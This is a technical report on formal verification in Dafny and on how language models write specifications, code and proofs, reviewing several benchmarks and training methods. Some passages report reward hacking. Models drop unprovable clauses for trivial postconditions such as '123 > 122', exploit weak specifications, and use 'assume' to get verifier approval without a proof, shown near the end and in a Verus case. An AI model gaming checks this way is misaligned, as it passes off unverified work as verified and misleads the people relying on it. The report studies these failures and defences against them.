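# Machine-Written Specifications and Proofs: How Language Models Verify Code in Dafny, and How to Tell When the Proof Says Nothing

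## Dafny and what a verifier's approval proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Someone writes this description, called the specification, in a formal language next to the executable code, called the implementation. Software called a verifier then checks that the two agree. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, not only the ones somebody thought to test. The specification and the implementation are both based on the requirement, which is what people want the program to do, usually stated in ordinary language.

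Language-model agents can now write the specification, the implementation and the proof together. This makes an old weakness of verification more pressing, because a proof is only as informative as the specification. Tan (2026) observes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that if the specification is subtly wrong or incomplete, the proof is inconsequential because the bug survives it. Some of the models Tan trained to write verified programs learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended task.

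Tan's models worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When Leino presented it in *Dafny* (2010), people mostly proved full correctness with pen and paper or with interactive proof assistants. Dafny instead passes the routine reasoning to an automatic solver. Otherwise it resembles an ordinary language, with assignments, loops and arrays. According to the Dafny reference manual, its compiler can produce C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years using Dafny to build a new authorization engine for a service that runs a billion times per second.

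### One method and its annotations

Take a small requirement: given a non-empty list of integers, return the largest element. A full specification has two clauses. Every element of the list is at most m, the returned value, and m is itself in the list. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a paper on generating verified Dafny programs in bulk, use the same pair of conditions for the larger of two numbers. Here are the two clauses in Dafny, above an implementation with a mistake in it:

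```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant 0 <= m
    invariant m == 0 || m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The mistake is the line `m := 0`. Because m starts at 0 and can only grow, the method returns 0 on the list [-3, -1], which does not contain 0. The result is right on any list with an element of 0 or more, so casual testing could easily miss the error. Starting m at `a[0]` fixes the error.

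The `requires` line is the precondition, which the method may assume about its inputs and calling code must establish (`|a|` is the length of the list). The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold of the result every time the method returns. When Dafny checks another method that calls `Largest`, it uses only these clauses, not the body of `Largest`.

The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. A loop may run any number of times, and the verifier cannot follow each run separately, so the programmer supplies a statement that is true when execution reaches the loop and still true after every pass. Herbert, Leino and Quaresma, in *Using Dafny, an Automatic Program Verifier*, lecture notes from a 2011 summer school, point out that the verifier keeps no other information from one pass to the next about the variables the loop changes. The proof will therefore fail if the invariant is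 true but leaves too much out.

Loop invariants are one kind of proof annotation, which helps the verifier finish a proof without changing what the program does. An assertion is an intermediate fact that Dafny must prove on the way to a harder one. A lemma states a fact through its own `requires` and `ensures` clauses and proves it in its body. Calling the lemma makes the fact available at that point. Annotations like these, and variables that exist only for the proof, are called ghost code. The compiler leaves ghost code, preconditions and postconditions out of the executable program. Only a method's `requires` and `ensures` clauses define what it guarantees to callers, so a file can contain pages of lemmas and still guarantee them almost nothing.

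### From the source text to the solver

The theory is much older than Dafny. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation, now known as the Hoare triple, that ties a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q together. In its modern form it is

{P} S {Q}

and it means: if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program.) The proviso about finishing matters. Hoare's worked example was division by repeated subtraction, for which he proved, with no precondition at all, that the remainder ends up smaller than the divisor. With a divisor of 0 the loop never ends, and the triple still holds because no result ever appears to contradict it. He described the property as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. Dafny closes this particular gap by proving termination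 as well, usually by guessing a quantity that shrinks with each pass. In `Largest` that quantity is `|a| - i`.

To check a triple, Dafny first translates the method into Boogie, a simpler intermediate language made for verification. The translation aims to ensure that if the Boogie program is correct, so is the Dafny program. Boogie then works backwards from the postcondition. It computes the weakest precondition wp(S, Q), which Bakšys and colleagues define as the necessary and sufficient condition for S to terminate in a state satisfying Q. What remains is a formula called the verification condition:

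P ⟹ wp(S, Q)

For an assignment, the verifier works backwards by substitution. For Q to hold after `x := f`, Q with f in place of x must hold before it. When `Largest` finds a bigger element, for example, it runs `m := a[i]` and then `i := i + 1`, after which the invariant "every element before position i is at most m" must hold again. The verifier starts from that invariant and replaces i with i + 1, then m with a[i], which gives "every element before position i + 1 is at most a[i]". This is true because the earlier elements were at most the old m, the `if` test has just established that a[i] exceeds the old m, and a[i] is at most itself.

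A loop as a whole produces three obligations, which Wu, Mendes and Abreu (2025), in *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, set out in Hoare's terms. The invariant must hold on arrival, each pass must preserve it, and once the loop test fails the invariant must imply the postcondition. `Largest` comes to grief on exit. At that point i equals |a|, and the clause `m in a` turns into this formula:

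i = |a| ∧ (∀k: 0 ≤ k < i ⟹ a[k] ≤ m) ∧ 0 ≤ m ∧ (m = 0 ∨ m ∈ a) ⟹ m ∈ a

Such formulas go to Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true and has built-in support for arithmetic and similar subjects. To check whether a verification condition always holds, Z3 looks for values that break it. The values a = [-3, -1], i = 2 and m = 0 break the condition here, because they make everything to the left of the last arrow true and m ∈ a false, so Dafny rejects the method. If Z3 establishes that no such values exist for any of the obligations, the method counts as verified. This means that the verifier has accepted it against the given specification, even if that specification is a poor one.

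Dafny can reject a program that meets its specification. Its tutorial gives two main causes of a verification error, which are that the code and the specification disagree or that Dafny cannot find the proof. Herbert and colleagues give an example of the second, a method that returns true unless it receives positive integers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³. No such integers exist, so the method always returns true, but Dafny cannot prove it.

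### Five specifications of the same faulty code

Now leave the body of `Largest` exactly as it stands, mistake and invariants included, and change only the specification above it.

| Specification | Dafny's result | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition: the list is both empty and non-empty. Postconditions: the two full clauses | Accepted | Contradictory; the proof is vacuous |
| m equals m | Accepted | Always true; the proof is vacuous |
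| Every element is at most m | Accepted | Weak |
| m is the larger of 0 and the greatest element | Accepted | Implementation-derived |
| Every element is at most m, and m is in the list | Rejected | Full |

With a contradictory precondition, P is false for every list, and an implication with a false left side is true whatever its right side is. Dafny therefore approves the method even though it violates its postconditions. It would also approve a body that returned 17, or one that read past the end of the list. Real contradictions can be harder to see than this one. An exercise in the Dafny tutorial asks which precondition would let the body `y := x + 1` compute the absolute value of x. If x is 0 or more, x + 1 never equals x, and if x is negative, x + 1 equals -x only at -1/2, which is not an integer. So `requires 2 * x == -1` makes the method verify, though it doesn't look like a contradiction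 at a glance. Other Dafny code ordinarily can't call the method, because a caller must prove the precondition. But the compiled method omits the `requires` clause, so an ordinary Java or C# program can call it unchecked.

If the postcondition is "m equals m", every result satisfies it, and wp(S, Q) reduces to the condition that S finishes without an error. Leaving out the `ensures` clauses has the same effect. Dafny still proves that every list index stays in range and that the loop ends, but the specification allows the method to return any number.

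A proof is vacuous if it succeeds without constraining the program's behaviour, because the assumptions contradict each other or because the postcondition is missing or always true. Both are extreme cases of what Hoare called the rules of consequence, under which a proven triple of precondition, program and postcondition stays proven if one strengthens the precondition or weakens the postcondition. Strengthening the precondition to "false", or weakening the postcondition to "true", makes the proof succeed regardless of what the program computes.

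A weak specification rules out some wrong behaviour but still admits results that the requirement forbids. "Every element is at most m" excludes a method that always returns 0, which fails on the list [5]. But it accepts the faulty code, and would also accept a method that returned the greatest element plus a thousand. Similarly, the tutorial has an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a body that returns 0 for every input verifies. Even when the body is correct, Dafny cannot prove in calling code that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because the postcondition does not imply it.

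"The larger of 0 and the greatest element" allows exactly one result for every list, but for [-3, -1] that result is wrong. An implementation-derived specification restates what the code does, including its errors, so the code satisfies it almost by construction. A specification can resemble the code and still be correct, though. The Dafny tutorial defines a function `abs` by the same case distinction as the method body, then recommends it for the postcondition, and that specification is correct. If `Largest` had started m at `a[0]`, a faithful restatement of the code would have been equivalent to the full specification. But when a specification's content comes from the code, agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right. The exception is a project whose requirement is to reproduce an existing program. Amazon's new authorization engine had to behave the same as its predecessor,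 so the old behaviour was what people wanted.

In the literature, "tautological" sometimes refers loosely to both always-true specifications and those derived from the implementation, but the two respond differently to a change in the code. If `Largest` is changed to return 17, the always-true specification "m equals m" still passes, while the implementation-derived "m is the larger of 0 and the greatest element" fails.

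### Three questions, and what a proof takes on trust

The word "verified" easily runs together three separate questions:

- Does the code meet the specification?
- Does the specification constrain anything?
- Does the specification match the requirement?

A verifier's approval shows only that the code meets the specification. The formula P ⟹ wp(S, Q) includes the precondition, the program and the postcondition, but not the English sentence about the largest element of a list. Software can partly check whether a specification constrains anything by looking for contradictory assumptions, but this check is separate from an ordinary proof attempt, which succeeds even when the assumptions conflict. Checking whether the specification matches the requirement takes evidence from outside the proof, such as a person's judgement or examples of correct results. The weak specification of `Largest` and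 the one derived from the implementation both constrain the result, but neither matches the requirement.

Even on the question a verifier does settle, its approval depends on the verifier's own code being correct. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct, and that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both. Such a bug in the verifier can let a false claim through, and one in the compiler can produce an executable that behaves differently from the source that Dafny approved. The three researchers built replacements for both tools, with machine-checked correctness proofs, for a subset of Dafny that includes while loops, arrays and mutually recursive methods. They compiled and ran 18 example programs with these tools. The subset is much smaller than the full language,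 so most Dafny users still rely on the ordinary tools.

Declared assumptions also have to be trusted, because Dafny accepts them without proof. An `assume` statement makes the verifier treat a condition as true from that point on. Dafny's own verification guide contains a lemma about 32-bit numbers that the tool cannot prove and that passes only because its body is `assume false`. Such statements remove a proof obligation but leave the file looking complete. The problem is common to verification tools. In the documentation for Verus, a verifier for Rust, *Assumptions and trusted components* warns that the code's correctness ultimately depends on the assumptions as well as on verification.

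The specification is the last item on the list, and the only one that better tools cannot remove. Hoare looked forward to a time when people would have proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, leaving confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", but only if the user's intentions had first been described rigorously. The Dafny tutorial sets the same condition when it says that Dafny proves that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" The tutorial justifies relying on annotations by arguing that they are shorter and more direct than code, and therefore easier to get right. That is plausible for `Largest`, which has one precondition and two postconditions to read, provided that whoever writes those three lines is thinking about the requirement and not copying them from the loop below.

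## How language models write specifications

A language model may write a specification from an English problem statement, a finished program with tests, or a bug report about a multi-file codebase. Researchers have tried all three, with very different results.

### From a problem statement

In early experiments, language models had to write the specification, implementation and proof annotations in one answer. In 2024 Misu, Lopes, Ma and Noble tested this on beginners' exercises from MBPP, a collection of "mostly basic" Python problems, which they adapted to Dafny. Bakšys and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, report that GPT-4 did best at the time and solved 53.4% of the tasks within five attempts. An answer counted if Dafny accepted it and its specification was not trivial. This rule excludes a postcondition like "m equals m", but it can still allow a weak one.

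ATLAS, a pipeline by Bakšys and colleagues, finishes the specification before generating any code. It starts with 12,800 programming-contest problems, each with an English statement, a working Python solution and test cases. A language model derives the Dafny method's signature from the Python solution and writes the `requires` and `ensures` clauses. It also turns the dataset's examples into Dafny tests and adds some of its own. Dafny checks the specification and tests for syntax errors, and another model, acting as a judge, turns the error messages into advice for the next attempt.

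The postconditions were often weak, and Bakšys and colleagues found that successive corrections in this repair loop weakened them further. Deleting a troublesome clause is an easy way to get rid of an error. They therefore added a check based on the test cases. The specification must hold for the known correct output and should fail for a deliberately wrong one. For a method that decides whether a list of numbers is an arithmetic progression, ATLAS produced no `ensures` clause without the check, but with it, the postcondition tied the answer to whether all neighbouring elements differ by the same amount.

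Once the specification passes, ATLAS freezes it, and a model writes the implementation and proof annotations. Models had trouble returning only the code when a specification contained several helper functions, so ATLAS lets them repeat the specification. It then checks that the `requires` clauses are unchanged and that every original `ensures` clause is still there, though models may add new ones. Finally, Dafny must verify the program, and the compiled version must pass the tests.

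Bakšys and colleagues report 2,751 verified programs, about a fifth of the problems they started with. Their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 4,417 successes, and they do not explain the difference. In that breakdown, the success rate falls from 47% on easy problems to 20% on very hard ones.

The last stage turns the programs and the failed attempts into 19,385 training examples. In 5,225 of them the task is to write a specification from the English statement, and in 2,353 it is to repair a faulty specification. In others it is to write code, repair code or add missing proof annotations. Bakšys and colleagues used the examples to fine-tune (train further) Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on the MBPP tasks, with five attempts allowed per task, rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. On DafnyBench, where the specification and code are given and only the proof annotations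 are missing, its score rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. Much larger general-purpose models do better on DafnyBench, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 89.2%.

When Bakšys and colleagues left out the test-based check on specifications, the MBPP score dropped to 58.4%, while the DafnyBench score barely changed. This is expected, since only the MBPP tasks require the model to write a specification. But MBPP scoring still requires only that Dafny accept the program and that the specification be non-trivial, so a higher score does not show how often the fine-tuned model's specifications match the English task descriptions.

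### Tests that check the specification

Often the code already exists, with comments and tests but nothing formal. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, start from such programs and use their tests to judge the specification. Their method exploits the fact that Dafny judges a call by the specification alone. Here is a test for the `Largest` method of the previous section:

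```dafny
method TestLargest() {
  var m := Largest([-3, -1]);
  assert m == -1;
}
```

Dafny checks this test without running it, by trying to prove the assertion from the `requires` and `ensures` clauses of `Largest`. Under the full specification, m is one of the two elements and at least as large as both, so the assertion follows, although Dafny may need a hint to prove it. The test fails under all four faulty specifications. Dafny rejects the call under the contradictory precondition, because no input can satisfy it. "m equals m" and "every element is at most m" both allow other values of m, and "the larger of 0 and the greatest element" forces m to be 0. That last specification would have passed a test on [2, 5], because the greatest element there is positive.

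In Faria and colleagues' method, a model receives the program, its comments and its tests, and generates all the missing annotations. Dafny then checks the method bodies and the test assertions together. If anything fails, the model tries to repair its output using the error messages, up to nine times. The prompts forbid shortcuts such as adding `assume` statements or deleting test assertions. Once the proof succeeds, a minimising program removes pieces of the annotations one at a time, keeping each removal if the proof still succeeds and takes no longer.

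They tried this on 110 programs, most of them refined versions of the Dafny MBPP exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run side by side, solved 47.3% on the first attempt and 98.2% within eight. Five fresh attempts without error messages solved only 57.3%. Repeated patches during repair made the programs 63% longer than the handwritten versions, and minimising reduced the excess to about 11%.

The researchers also compared the specifications with those written by human experts and judged 106 of the 110 logically equivalent. The other four matched the code where it differed from the comment. Three left out a restriction on the inputs, in one case that an array must not be empty, because the code worked without it. One guaranteed more than the comment required. Ordinary tests miss these errors, since a specification that guarantees too much still satisfies every assertion. To catch them,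 Faria and colleagues wrote statements that Dafny should *not* be able to prove. For example, if a search may return any position where a value occurs, Dafny should be unable to prove that it returns the first. These statements exposed all four errors, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them.

This is the best result so far for machine-written Dafny specifications compared with an independent standard. However, the programs were short, their code was correct, and the researchers had refined the tests for this purpose.

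### Why rewarding acceptance favours trivial specifications

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The language model produces a group of candidates, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring candidates more likely. Two projects have used it to teach small models to add specifications and proof annotations to bare Dafny code. Both compare each candidate's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

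Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes candidates with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Dafny's approval is a poor measure of a specification's quality, but it is the obvious thing to reward because it is automatic and hard to fake. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a candidate 0.05 if its output contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. If these were the only rewards, a full specification could never score higher than an empty one and would often score lower. A candidate with the postcondition "true" would always score 0.50, while a candidate with the full specification of `Largest` would score 0.50 if it also found the right loop invariants and 0.20 if it did not.

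In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) found that models rewarded only for valid syntax and acceptance by Dafny dropped the clauses they could not prove and replaced them with trivial ones. These included the postconditions `123 > 122` and `"abc" == "abc"`. One method had to find the position of a letter in a grid. The reference specification required the returned position to hold the letter, but the model's postcondition required only that each coordinate lie between -1 and the size of the grid. Passing Dafny became so easy that the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, succeeded with 92.8% of its programs, about the same as a model 28 times its size.

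### Comparing with a reference specification

Yan and colleagues responded with what they call a subset reward. Writing a specification by hand is slow (they cite a figure of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to annotate 50 entry-level programs), so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reference specifications for their training programs. A candidate earns the reward if Dafny can prove two implications about it:

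Pre_ref ⟹ Pre_new

Pre_ref ⟹ (Post_new ⟹ Post_ref)

The first test requires the new precondition to accept every input the reference accepts. The second requires the new postcondition to guarantee at least as much as the reference does on those inputs. If the reference is the full specification of `Largest`, a contradictory precondition fails the first test. The postcondition "every element is at most m" fails the second, because it does not imply that m is in the list.

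In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding this reward raised the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference from 37.3% to 55.3%. Acceptance fell from 92.6% to 85.9% because the model was attempting harder proofs. The gain carried over only partly to less familiar material. On programs that combine several interacting functions, the best 14-billion-parameter model wrote specifications at least as strong as the reference in 7.7% of cases, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

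The subset reward is all or nothing, and a specification earns nothing extra for being stronger than the reference. Huang and colleagues show the consequence with a method that searches a list for an item by name and returns true or false. The reference postcondition requires only that the item be in the list if the method returns true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. A model they trained with a subset-style reward added that the method must return true if the item comes first in the list. This specification was stronger than the reference and earned full marks, but it still allowed the method to wrongly return false for an item further down.

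### Counting the wrong outputs a specification rejects

SpecRL replaces the comparison with a graded score. Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program, and Huang and colleagues run the program to get the true outputs. The language model then suggests wrong outputs that a careless specification might let through. The full reward is:

r = r_extract + r_compile + r_verify + 0.50 × (wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried)

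Only candidates that verify can receive the last term. A program that returns the largest element of a list, or -1 for an empty list, shows how this term works. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right output is 5, and the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output is 99.

One candidate requires a non-empty list and ensures that every element is at most m. It rejects only the 3, and it gets no credit for the empty list because its precondition excludes that input. It scores 1/4 on the last term and 0.625 in total. A second candidate drops the precondition and also ensures that m is in the list whenever the list is non-empty. It rejects everything except the 99, so it scores 3/4 on the last term and 0.875 in total. The two candidates would have tied at 0.50 if only acceptance had counted.

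This reward can still favor an empty specification. A specification that rejects every wrong output scores 1.0 if its proof succeeds and 0.20 if it fails, so a model that finds the proof with probability p has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8p. The empty specification always scores 0.50, which is higher whenever p is below 3/8. For small models, p is far below that on difficult programs. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to any candidate that contains `ensures true` or `requires false`, uses `assume`, or alters the code.

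They tested the result on 232 long programs not used in training. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Accepted by Dafny | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.21% | 21.35% |
| Reward for matching or exceeding a reference | 14.22% | 19.98% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% |

Huang and colleagues describe these gains over the starting model as 50% and 26%, which is correct in relative terms. Each gain is less than six percentage points, and about five programs in six still have no accepted answer. Acceptance rose even though stronger specifications are harder to prove. They explain that these programs contain methods that call one another, so a weak specification for one method can make its callers impossible to prove.

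A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse when either half of the reward was removed. Its specifications became weaker without the term for rejecting wrong outputs. When the verification term was removed instead, the specifications rejected more wrong outputs than ever, but Dafny accepted fewer of the programs than before reinforcement learning began.

Both projects define a "strong" specification relative to the code. SpecRL treats any output the program does not produce as wrong. If it trained on the faulty `Largest`, which returns 0 for [-3, -1], it could reward a specification for rejecting -1, the correct answer. Re:Form's reference specifications have a similar weakness, since Claude wrote them for existing code and Dafny had to prove that the code met them.

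### What a correct specification is worth

The programs so far are small and mostly self-contained. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on existing Python projects. An agent reads a bug report, changes the code and succeeds if its patch passes hidden tests. The paper uses three verification tools in place of Dafny: Nagini, which checks Python; Velvet, which is based on the proof assistant Lean and uses an automatic solver; and Lean itself, in which the agent writes the proof.

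Ma and colleagues first produced a formal specification for every issue, using agents that could see the correct patch and the hidden tests. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie within the plot's bounds and some point to touch each side. These are the two conditions from `Largest`, applied to four edges. They kept a specification only if the corrected code verified against it, the buggy code did not, and a panel of language models found no fault with it.

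They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help.

| What the agent received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The bug report and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| Also the functions and files to change, but no specification | 88.2% |
| Also a verifier and the correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| Also the correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

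The ranges cover the three verification tools. The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification, but a correct one raised its success rate by about ten points. Part of that gain comes from localisation, meaning that the specification shows the agent which functions need work. The third row isolates this effect by giving the agent only the locations. Localisation accounts for 3.2 points, and the formal specification adds another 6.9 on average.

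The 6.9-point gain comes from knowing exactly what the fix should do. Bug reports are vague, but the agents that wrote the correct specifications had adjusted them so that code meeting the specifications would pass the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints about the fix, but a few still reveal somewhat more than the bug report. The formal notation does not explain the gain, since plain English did at least as well on the same tests.

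Under stricter scoring, the success rate was higher with formal specifications than with the English version. For the formal specifications, Ma and colleagues also required the agent's code to verify and its patch to match that code, and the success rate barely changed, ending between 93.6% and 95.0%. For the English version, auditing models searched for inputs on which the agent's patch and the original fix behaved differently, and the rate dropped from 97.8% to 80.0%. These results are hard to compare directly, because a proof is a more thorough check of whatever the specification covers, but the search could also find differences that the specification doesn't cover.

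To find out why the agent's own specifications did not help, Ma and colleagues asked it to write specifications without fixing anything and had three models audit them. Between 46.0% and 61.4% passed, depending on the tool. The specifications were seldom too weak for the functions they described, with buggy code able to satisfy them in only 3.9% of cases. Far more often, in 42.5% of cases, they left out part of the behaviour that the issue required, typically because a fix touched several functions and the specification covered only some.

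Another of their results fits this diagnosis. Agents that knew which functions to change, and then wrote their own specifications and verified against them, resolved 89.6% to 92.0% of the issues. That is better than localisation alone, even though the scoring also required a successful proof. Self-written specifications may start to help once the agent has been told what they need to cover, though the difference is only a few points.

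The agent's specifications also failed the audit more often when it failed to resolve the issue (92.3%) than when it succeeded (50.5%). The auditors did not know whether the agent had succeeded, but hard issues could easily cause both kinds of failure, so the difference does not prove that bad specifications caused the failed fixes.

### Obvious and subtle properties

Hillel Wayne (2026) is more critical in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. He helps clients use TLA+ and Alloy, languages for formally modeling a system's design. He looked at a project whose specifications a language model had written. Its Alloy file defines an import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. The file then checks that unsigned data cannot enter when the policy forbids it, which follows directly from the definition. Wayne calls such checks tautologically true. In this report's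 terms, they are closer to implementation-derived specifications, because they would fail if somebody changed the definition. The file also did not compile, so its owner had evidently never run it.

Wayne says that almost every AI-written formal specification he sees includes "obvious properties" but misses "subtle" ones. Obvious properties catch a forgotten condition or a variable that nobody updated. Subtle properties fail because of concurrency or because two events several steps apart interact badly, and he argues that they are the reason to use formal methods. He and a client explicitly asked Claude for a good liveness property (a statement that something must eventually happen) or a good property of a system's individual steps, but could not get one.

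This is one expert's judgement, based on a single worked example and his general experience rather than a count of cases. It does not contradict the high scores of Faria and colleagues, because their programs run one step after another and return a result, so they contain none of the interactions Wayne has in mind, and what matters is already in their comments and tests. His complaint is closer to the finding of Ma and colleagues that the model described individual functions well but left out behaviour that nobody had pointed to.

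Wayne himself gives reasons for doubt. He describes a TLA+ specification, also written with a language model, that contains a far more demanding property, that no read may return data older than the latest committed version. But its author was an expert, and the system already had a complete specification in another formal language. Wayne has noticed that he too gets more out of a model than most of his clients do, so it is unclear how much the tools help people who do not already know what to ask for. He wrote in March 2026 that the whole article might be "laughably obsolete by June".

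## How agents write code and proofs against a fixed specification

When the specification already exists, an agent only has to write code that meets the given `requires` and `ensures` clauses, plus enough proof annotations for Dafny to confirm that it does. In some tasks the code is also provided, and the agent writes only the annotations.

### The verify-and-repair loop

Most of these agents run the same loop. The model drafts the code and annotations, and the surrounding software passes the file to Dafny. If Dafny rejects it, the software returns the error messages to the model, which revises the draft. The loop ends when Dafny accepts the file or the agent uses up a fixed budget of attempts, time or money.

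Suppose a model has to implement `Largest` against its full specification, and drafts this:

```dafny
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, because it starts from the first element instead of 0. Dafny still rejects it, reporting that it could not prove the first postcondition when the method returns. All Dafny knows after the loop is that the loop test failed and the invariants hold, so it has to prove this:

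i = |a| ∧ m ∈ a ⟹ ∀k: 0 ≤ k < |a| ⟹ a[k] ≤ m

The values a = [1, 5], i = 2 and m = 1 refute the formula. The program never reaches that state, since it would have raised m to 5, but neither invariant rules it out. The model's revision adds one line to the loop:

```dafny
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
```

When the loop starts, i is 1, so the invariant only compares a[0] with m, which are equal. Each iteration preserves the invariant, by the substitution argument in the first section. When the loop exits, i equals |a|, so the invariant becomes the missing postcondition and the proof succeeds.

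The error message does not show whether the code or the annotations are at fault, so the model has to work that out. The version that started with `m := 0` also failed on a postcondition, and no invariant could have made it verify. Repairs are usually short. Tan notes that a model working in Dafny often needs only compact annotations that give the solver the right intermediate facts, not a long proof script.

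### AxDafny and the limits of a verified answer

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the model up to 20 attempts. On each one, the model sees its previous draft, the response to that draft, and running notes on what it learned from earlier failures.

Breen and colleagues first tested AxDafny on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that are missing only their annotations. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of them in a single attempt. With AxDafny it solved 725, or 92.7%, and most of the gain came in the first five attempts. Breen and colleagues report that this is 6.5 points above the strongest earlier result. The margin may be smaller, since Bakšys and colleagues had listed 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, though perhaps under different conditions.

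For the harder task of writing both the code and the proof, the researchers built LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 competitive-programming problems. A model drafted the Dafny specifications, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them. The agent receives the problem in English and the specification. The researchers also compiled some of the verified programs to Python and ran the original contest tests on them.

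| Difficulty | Problems | Verified by GPT-5.5 in one attempt | Verified by AxDafny | Of these, passed the contest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | Not reported |

Overall, AxDafny verified 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for the single attempt. Extra attempts alone would explain some of this gain, but Faria and colleagues found that fresh attempts without error messages helped far less than repair. On the easy problems, AxDafny's success rate also varied by model, from 52% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 86% with GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting.

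Only 38 of the 127 verified easy and medium programs passed the contest tests. Of the rest, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. Breen and colleagues conclude that verification and runtime tests measure different things. These specifications define the right answer but generally set no limit on time or memory, and a slow algorithm is often easier to prove correct. Dafny's Python versions of sets and maps are also slow, so the agent's choice of algorithm is only part of the problem. None of the failures was a wrong answer, which is some evidence that the specifications are right, although a program that times out on a test gives no answer to check.

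### Planning the proof along with the program

An agent can also make the proof harder than necessary by settling on the code first. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with programs that find the largest element of a list in Lean, where the agent has to write the proof itself. One program compares the first element with the largest of the rest. Its proof follows the same steps, and the statement to prove at each step is the specification itself.

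Another program uses a standard library function to carry a running maximum along the list. It is shorter, but its proof needs a more general statement about a running maximum with any starting value, which isn't in the specification. An agent that has already chosen this program may not realize it needs that statement until several proofs have failed.

P³ therefore plans the program and its proof together. The agent sketches several candidate plans, each describing the program's structure, the library functions it will use and the lemmas its proof will need. It discards incoherent plans and picks the one with the least to prove. It fixes small errors in place, but goes back to planning if the proof needs a lemma or an algorithm missing from the plan.

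Li and colleagues tested P³ on three Lean benchmarks with four models. In all 12 combinations, P³ solved more tasks than either a plain agent or a program-first agent, beating the better of the two by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, it beat an agent that planned the program but not the proof by 3.3 to 8.3 points. On the most expensive quarter of the tasks, it also cut costs by up to 40%.

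Each combination ran only once, and a lead of 4.6 points on the 108-task benchmark is just five tasks, so the consistency across all 12 is more convincing than any single difference. Agents also sometimes satisfied a specification with an exponential-time program, the same problem that caused AxDafny's timeouts. On the two existing benchmarks, the researchers added an English instruction to each task specifying the expected algorithm or running time.

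Testing invariants before trying to prove them can also save effort. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026), Claude writes a Python copy of the algorithm and runs it on random inputs, checking each proposed invariant as it runs. For `Largest`, this would quickly rule out the invariant "every element of the list is at most m", which is usually false until the loop reaches the largest element.

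With this workflow they verified 37 complex algorithms, mostly on graphs, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a graph stays connected after any two vertices are removed. Many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days, with a person supervising and sometimes suggesting a change of approach.

### Getting approval without a proof

The loop stops when Dafny accepts the file, and there are easier ways to achieve that than finding a proof. In the first draft of `Largest`, the agent could have left out the missing invariant and added this line after the loop:

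```dafny
  assume forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m;
```

Dafny would then accept the method. The condition is true here, but the same line would also hide a real mistake. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports a case in Verus where a model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model put the condition it was supposed to prove inside an `assume`.

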